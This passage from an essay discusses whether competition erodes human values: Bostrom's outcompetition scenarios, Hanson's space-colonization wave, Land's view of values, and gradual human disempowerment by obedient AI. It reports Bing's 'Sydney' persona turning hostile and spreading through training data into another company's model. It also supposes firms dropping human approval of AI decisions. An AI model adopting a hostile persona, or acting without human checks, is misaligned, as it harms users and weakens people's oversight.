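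Bostrom distinguishes two ways for the agents that enjoy life to be outcompeted. They may lose their resources and die out, or they may survive with a shrinking share of a growing total. Suppose aligned agents own 90 of the 100 units of resources that have been claimed, the law protects their property perfectly, and another 900 units are unclaimed. If their rivals claim the other 900 first, the aligned share falls to 9 per cent, although nobody has taken anything from them. He would still call this a disaster because of the good lives that those 900 units could have supported. Someone who cares mainly about those already alive might call it tolerable.

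The 900 aligned agents would also begin with a large majority. Bostrom thinks advanced agents might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, so some who enjoy life could bargain for a place on the winning side. The 900 could go further and set the terms before the first round, which would amount to the singleton Bostrom proposes as a remedy.

He argues only that past progress is a poor reason to expect competition to keep producing things we value, not that either scenario is likely. In his scenarios, the future that competition produces is not clearly worse than a universe full of paperclips, since nobody is there to enjoy either one. Competition is worse mainly because it can lead to such a future from a good start.

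### Colonists at the edge of settled space

Some astronomers have expected competition to improve the character of civilisations. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) quotes Michael Papagiannis, who thought that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, so that "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" would fill the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued similarly that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their weapons. These are also selection arguments, but they assume an environment that selects against expansion. Sagan and Newman saw that peacefulness would then have to extend to nearly every individual. Even a few peaceful individuals who wanted more land would be enough to start a wave of settlement.

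In Hanson's model of such a wave, colonists send probes, which he calls seeds, to places with resources, such as stars. Each new colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. He assumes that colonists differ in their values, that nobody controls them, and that the first seed to land at a star gets it.

Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives the journey. Each colony then leads to ten more, though one would be enough to continue its lineage. Some colonists will therefore leave earlier with fewer seeds, or fly faster and lose more of them, and will get ahead of the others. This continues until an average of one seed per colony survives. At the edge of settled space, losses between colonies then offset the enormous growth within them.

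Those losses make it worthwhile to build tough seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, a seed that can penetrate twice as much dust has a one-in-a-million chance, and doubling its toughness again raises that to one in a thousand. Colonists would put their resources into whatever kept them at the front, and Hanson expects even those who fell behind to hurry after the wave instead of building lasting civilisations.

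Suppose 90 of the first 100 colonies are aligned, and each takes 1 per cent longer than its rivals to send out seeds because its people stop to build good lives. If a generation takes 1,000 years, the aligned colonies' seeds arrive ten years late in the first generation and 1,000 years late after 100 generations, so their rivals' seeds have already landed. Once the wave of colonization has spread ten times as far as the aligned colonies did, it encloses 1,000 times the volume.

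But the wave would not use up everything. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would skip resources that take a long time to exploit, which he thinks could explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight. Slower settlers might follow and live on what the first wave left, which would give the aligned colonies a second chance. He says he has not thought much about these later waves.

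His result also requires many generations. *Space races*, a paper on fast settlement of the universe, notes that the short hops in his model give selection a long time to act, while probes that travel very long distances go through few generations. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations if each hop covers 10 light-years, but only one if a probe flies the whole way. The aligned colonists could also race as hard as anyone and put off living good lives, as Shulman's patient civilisation does.

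### Whether to judge the winners by human values

Both Bostrom and the people who worry about paperclips judge the future by what humans value now. Land, whose ideas lumpenspace defends, rejects that standard. Malcolm Pollack's blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land as saying that nature has only ever produced terminal values "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy is overgrowth, so on this view love and justice are aids to reproduction that people have come to want for their own sake. Land concludes that self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity are the only real purposes. If he is right, nothing important is lost when competition eliminates all other values.

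Pollack accepts that Land may be right about where values came from, but replies that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose any goal, including the happiness of human societies. This seems right, because explaining how people came to love their children doesn't give them a reason to stop. Bostrom makes a related point against the idea that fitter agents deserve to win. A plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

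Land also imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because anyone who refuses has to trust something other than intelligence to decide what is right. One critic answered that Gandhi could instead look for a safer pill, or first think harder about which changes to his values would be improvements.

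Even a reader who sides with Land about the pill has little reason to welcome unrestricted competition. Such a reader values intelligence, but competition favours whatever spreads. In the 90 per cent case, he might approve if the 100 unaligned agents won because they were cleverer, but they might instead win because they copied themselves sooner, as a Tierra parasite does because it has only 45 instructions.

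Hanson (2008) returned to the settlement of space and asked what "personalities" our descendants will have, meaning their strategies, goals and habits. He expects the answer to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period, because selection will decide if they don't. In later blog posts he has been less worried than most about this prospect. He argues that much of the fear of AI with strange values is a fear of change, because human descendants would also differ from us. People today hold many values that would have appalled their ancestors, and few of us wish those ancestors had been able to prevent the change.

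This is a good objection to the assumption that every departure from present values is a loss. The disappearance of the 900 aligned agents might be no worse than that of medieval Europe, but only if their successors have lives that can go well. Our ancestors' values gave way to those of other people who also felt pain and enjoyed company. If Bostrom's economy of unconscious programs replaced us, there would be nobody whose point of view we were failing to appreciate.

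### Losing influence without hostile AI

People could also lose out even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. If AI does her work more cheaply, she loses her income and the coffee industry no longer has a reason to serve her.

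Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would hand over decisions to AIs for the reasons Hendrycks gives, but their argument does not require the AIs to become selfish. They add that employers must pay taxes and meet safety rules for human staff but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they also have less reason to train for it, which makes the AI harder to do without.

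The same could happen to governments. States have educated their citizens and given them political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and defended itself with machines would need its citizens much less. They could still vote, but companies that profited from AI would have more money to influence elections.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its believers eventually runs out of them. If AIs can spread ideas among themselves, an idea can survive without human believers, so it could do more harm before it disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a persona spreading through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became an emotional and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which entered the training data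 of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The harm was small, and developers now usually train against such behaviour.

Like Bostrom, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative losses from absolute ones. Suppose people's share of income falls from 60 to 6 per cent while the economy grows twentyfold. Their income has doubled, so they may feel better off. But if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold, people can afford only a tenth as much of each as before. Kulveit and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the life of cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

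Suppose that 900 of 1,000 equally large companies require a person to approve their AI's major decisions and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the other 100 drop the requirement and grow by 15 per cent. The 100 would own more than half of the total capital after about 24 years, or sooner if some of the 900 dropped the requirement to save themselves. This could happen even if all the AIs were perfectly obedient. An AI that cared about people in general might object, but its owner could then replace it with one that did not.

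*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because customers who have lost their incomes stop buying things, and voters who have lost their jobs may elect a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as money and influence move away from people. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed if voters act while governments still need them.
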